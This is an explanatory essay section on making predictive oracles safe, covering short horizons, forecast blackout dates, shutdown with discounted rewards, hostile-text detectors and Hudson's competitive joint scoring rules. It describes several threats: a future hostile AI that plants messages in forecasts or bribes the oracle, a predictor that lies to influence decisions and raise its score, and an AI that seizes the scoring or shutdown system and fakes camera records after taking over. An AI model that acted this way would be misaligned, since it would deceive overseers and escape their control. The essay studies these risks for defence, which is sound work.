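Among several precautions against message chains, Armstrong suggested using only oracles that look a few minutes ahead. If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in a month, and the risk is spread evenly over that month, its chance of arising in any given five minutes is about one in 860,000. An AI that did arise in those five minutes would have almost no time to write hostile text or reward the oracle. Armstrong thought this was a reason to allow longer answers when the horizon is shorter.

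A team can use short horizons to protect itself without anyone's permission, unless other people's long forecasts influence the text it is predicting. Breaking every chain would require worldwide coordination, which cousin_it listed as a drawback of short horizons. Short horizons also don't help if a hostile AI is already hiding. Their biggest drawback is that they make forecasts less useful. A five-minute forecast may help a trader, but it won't save a researcher a year of work.

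Armstrong's second idea allows longer forecasts. Everyone agrees on a date that no oracle's forecast may cover, say 1 July. An oracle questioned in January can forecast up to the end of June, and people can question new oracles from 2 July. A hostile AI that arises in August can't pass a message back to January, because no forecast made before 1 July extends past it.

But an AI that arises in March can still send text to January. Leaving more dates uncovered by any forecast would limit how far back a message could travel, but it would also shorten the forecasts. Everyone with a powerful oracle has to join the agreement, and people in the erased world have to keep it too. A single secret forecast from June to August would let messages cross the gap again. Still, inspectors might find it easier to enforce a ban on forecasting across one date than to check the length of every forecast, particularly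 if only a few companies ran such oracles.

Operators can also shut the oracle down, giving it no reward or a negative one, if a hostile AI seems about to take over. This mainly defends against an AI that offers the oracle a reward. To deliver that reward, the AI would have to seize the shutdown system before the shutdown took effect. Armstrong thought that protecting this system from an outside AI might be easier than keeping a shutdown button working on the hostile AI itself, because people would design both the oracle and its box.

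He combined shutdown with rewards that arrive throughout the year and matter less the later they come. The oracle keeps them only if nobody shuts it down before the year ends. If each day's reward is worth 5% less to the oracle than the previous day's, a hostile AI that takes control after 200 days can influence only about one part in 28,500 of the total value. The oracle would then lose by accepting the AI's deal if doing so made shutdown even slightly more likely. This assumes that the AI can't offer more than the normal maximum reward. The scheme also gives the oracle very little incentive to forecast the end of the year well.

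Shutting the system down when a takeover is detected also keeps hostile text from that takeover out of the forecast, because the system then never scores a forecast. If the risk of takeover is 1% and the detector catches nine in ten takeovers, the chance of a hostile forecast falls to about 0.1%. But the forecast's readers also get no warning of the takeovers the detector would catch.

One commenter proposed that the oracle output an error message if a detector finds a hostile AI in the predicted world. Operators would still get a warning, but they wouldn't see what the AI had written. For a counterfactual oracle, operators could set the scoring system to replace the real text with the same error message after an alarm, so that the oracle forecasts the error message and not the AI's text. This requires no agreement with other companies, but it needs a working detector and a scoring system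 that survives long enough to record the alarm.

### Less careful users

A careful team can't control how others use the same kind of model. Hubinger and colleagues expect rivals to copy a successful predictor because training something different would be expensive. Once rivals have one, asking it a dangerous question takes almost no effort. Even if only one laboratory has such a model, an employee might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices on the day they plan to retire, and read text written by a hostile AI.

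Suppose 10,000 people each ask one long-range question. Each answer has an independent 1% chance of containing hostile text, and one hostile text in a thousand leads to a disaster. Each person has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. A careful team's forecasts also become more dangerous, because they describe a world in which all those people are reading and acting on their own answers.

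Competition discourages caution. The participant who suggested differential privacy imagined traders using forecasts of share prices, some of which might be fake, and joked that whoever assumed the lowest risk of a hostile AI would win the market. A trader who adds enough noise to be safe has worse information than one who adds none, but the danger created by leaving out the noise falls on everybody.

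Hubinger and colleagues suggest automatic filters for obviously unsafe questions, strict rules inside laboratories and strong security for the models. Filters would stop the employee curious about retirement, but not a rival with a stolen copy of the model. Hubinger and colleagues also worry about people who want dangerous answers. A government could ask for weapon designs from a world in which war had prevented advanced AI. Conditions that exclude AI authors don't help in this case, because the harmful text would come from humans.

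### A forecast for each possible action

Instead of erasing forecasts, people can ask what will happen after each action they might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor says 90%, they get the care, their risk falls to 20%, and the forecast is badly wrong. The predictor scores best by forecasting exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the extra care.

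The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and score only the forecast for the action it takes. A single predictor still has a reason to lie. If the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the outcome is easier to predict without the care, so the predictor scores best by claiming that the care would make things even worse. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody tests the false claim.

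Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and subtracting the average of the others' scores from each predictor's own. Making the patient's death more predictable then no longer helps a predictor, because it raises every predictor's score equally. A predictor gains only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that, under suitable rules for choosing an action, the decision-maker always takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities.

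To test this, Hudson trained small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the networks' forecasts for the chosen action became accurate, but their forecasts across all the actions got worse, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. The training deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the decision, so this is good evidence that competition can remove that incentive, but it is weak evidence of how large models would behave.

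The proof also assumes that all predictors have the same information, and the list of actions has to be detailed enough. If people ask only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what they order. A longer list needn't take much more work. Hudson shows that people can repeatedly compare two halves of it, so about twenty comparisons are enough for a million actions.

These forecasts have a clear advantage over a counterfactual oracle's because they describe what will happen when people read the answer and act on it. Readers don't have to allow for the difference between two worlds, and nobody has to go without an answer. Bengio and colleagues also want a predictor that can forecast the consequences of actions without gaining from them, but they rely on its training rather than on competition. They would even forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a model by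 their errors after release, since that could favour a version whose forecasts changed the world.

Neither approach removes a hostile AI from the future that the predictors describe. If the only possible outcomes are "the patient lives" and "the patient dies", the answer is too short to carry a message from such an AI. But if people ask what researchers will write next year if a certain project is funded, an accurate answer can contain hostile text, just as a counterfactual oracle's can. An AI that seized the scoring system could also give both predictors the highest possible score, so that they no longer compete.

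Such an AI could also make a disastrous action look successful by controlling what the cameras record. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wouldn't trust a prediction that the world will look wonderful after somebody releases a powerful AI. They think people probably could trust a prediction of ruin, and that developers who saw one might decide not to release the system. But they would get no such warning about an AI that could keep everything looking normal after it took over.
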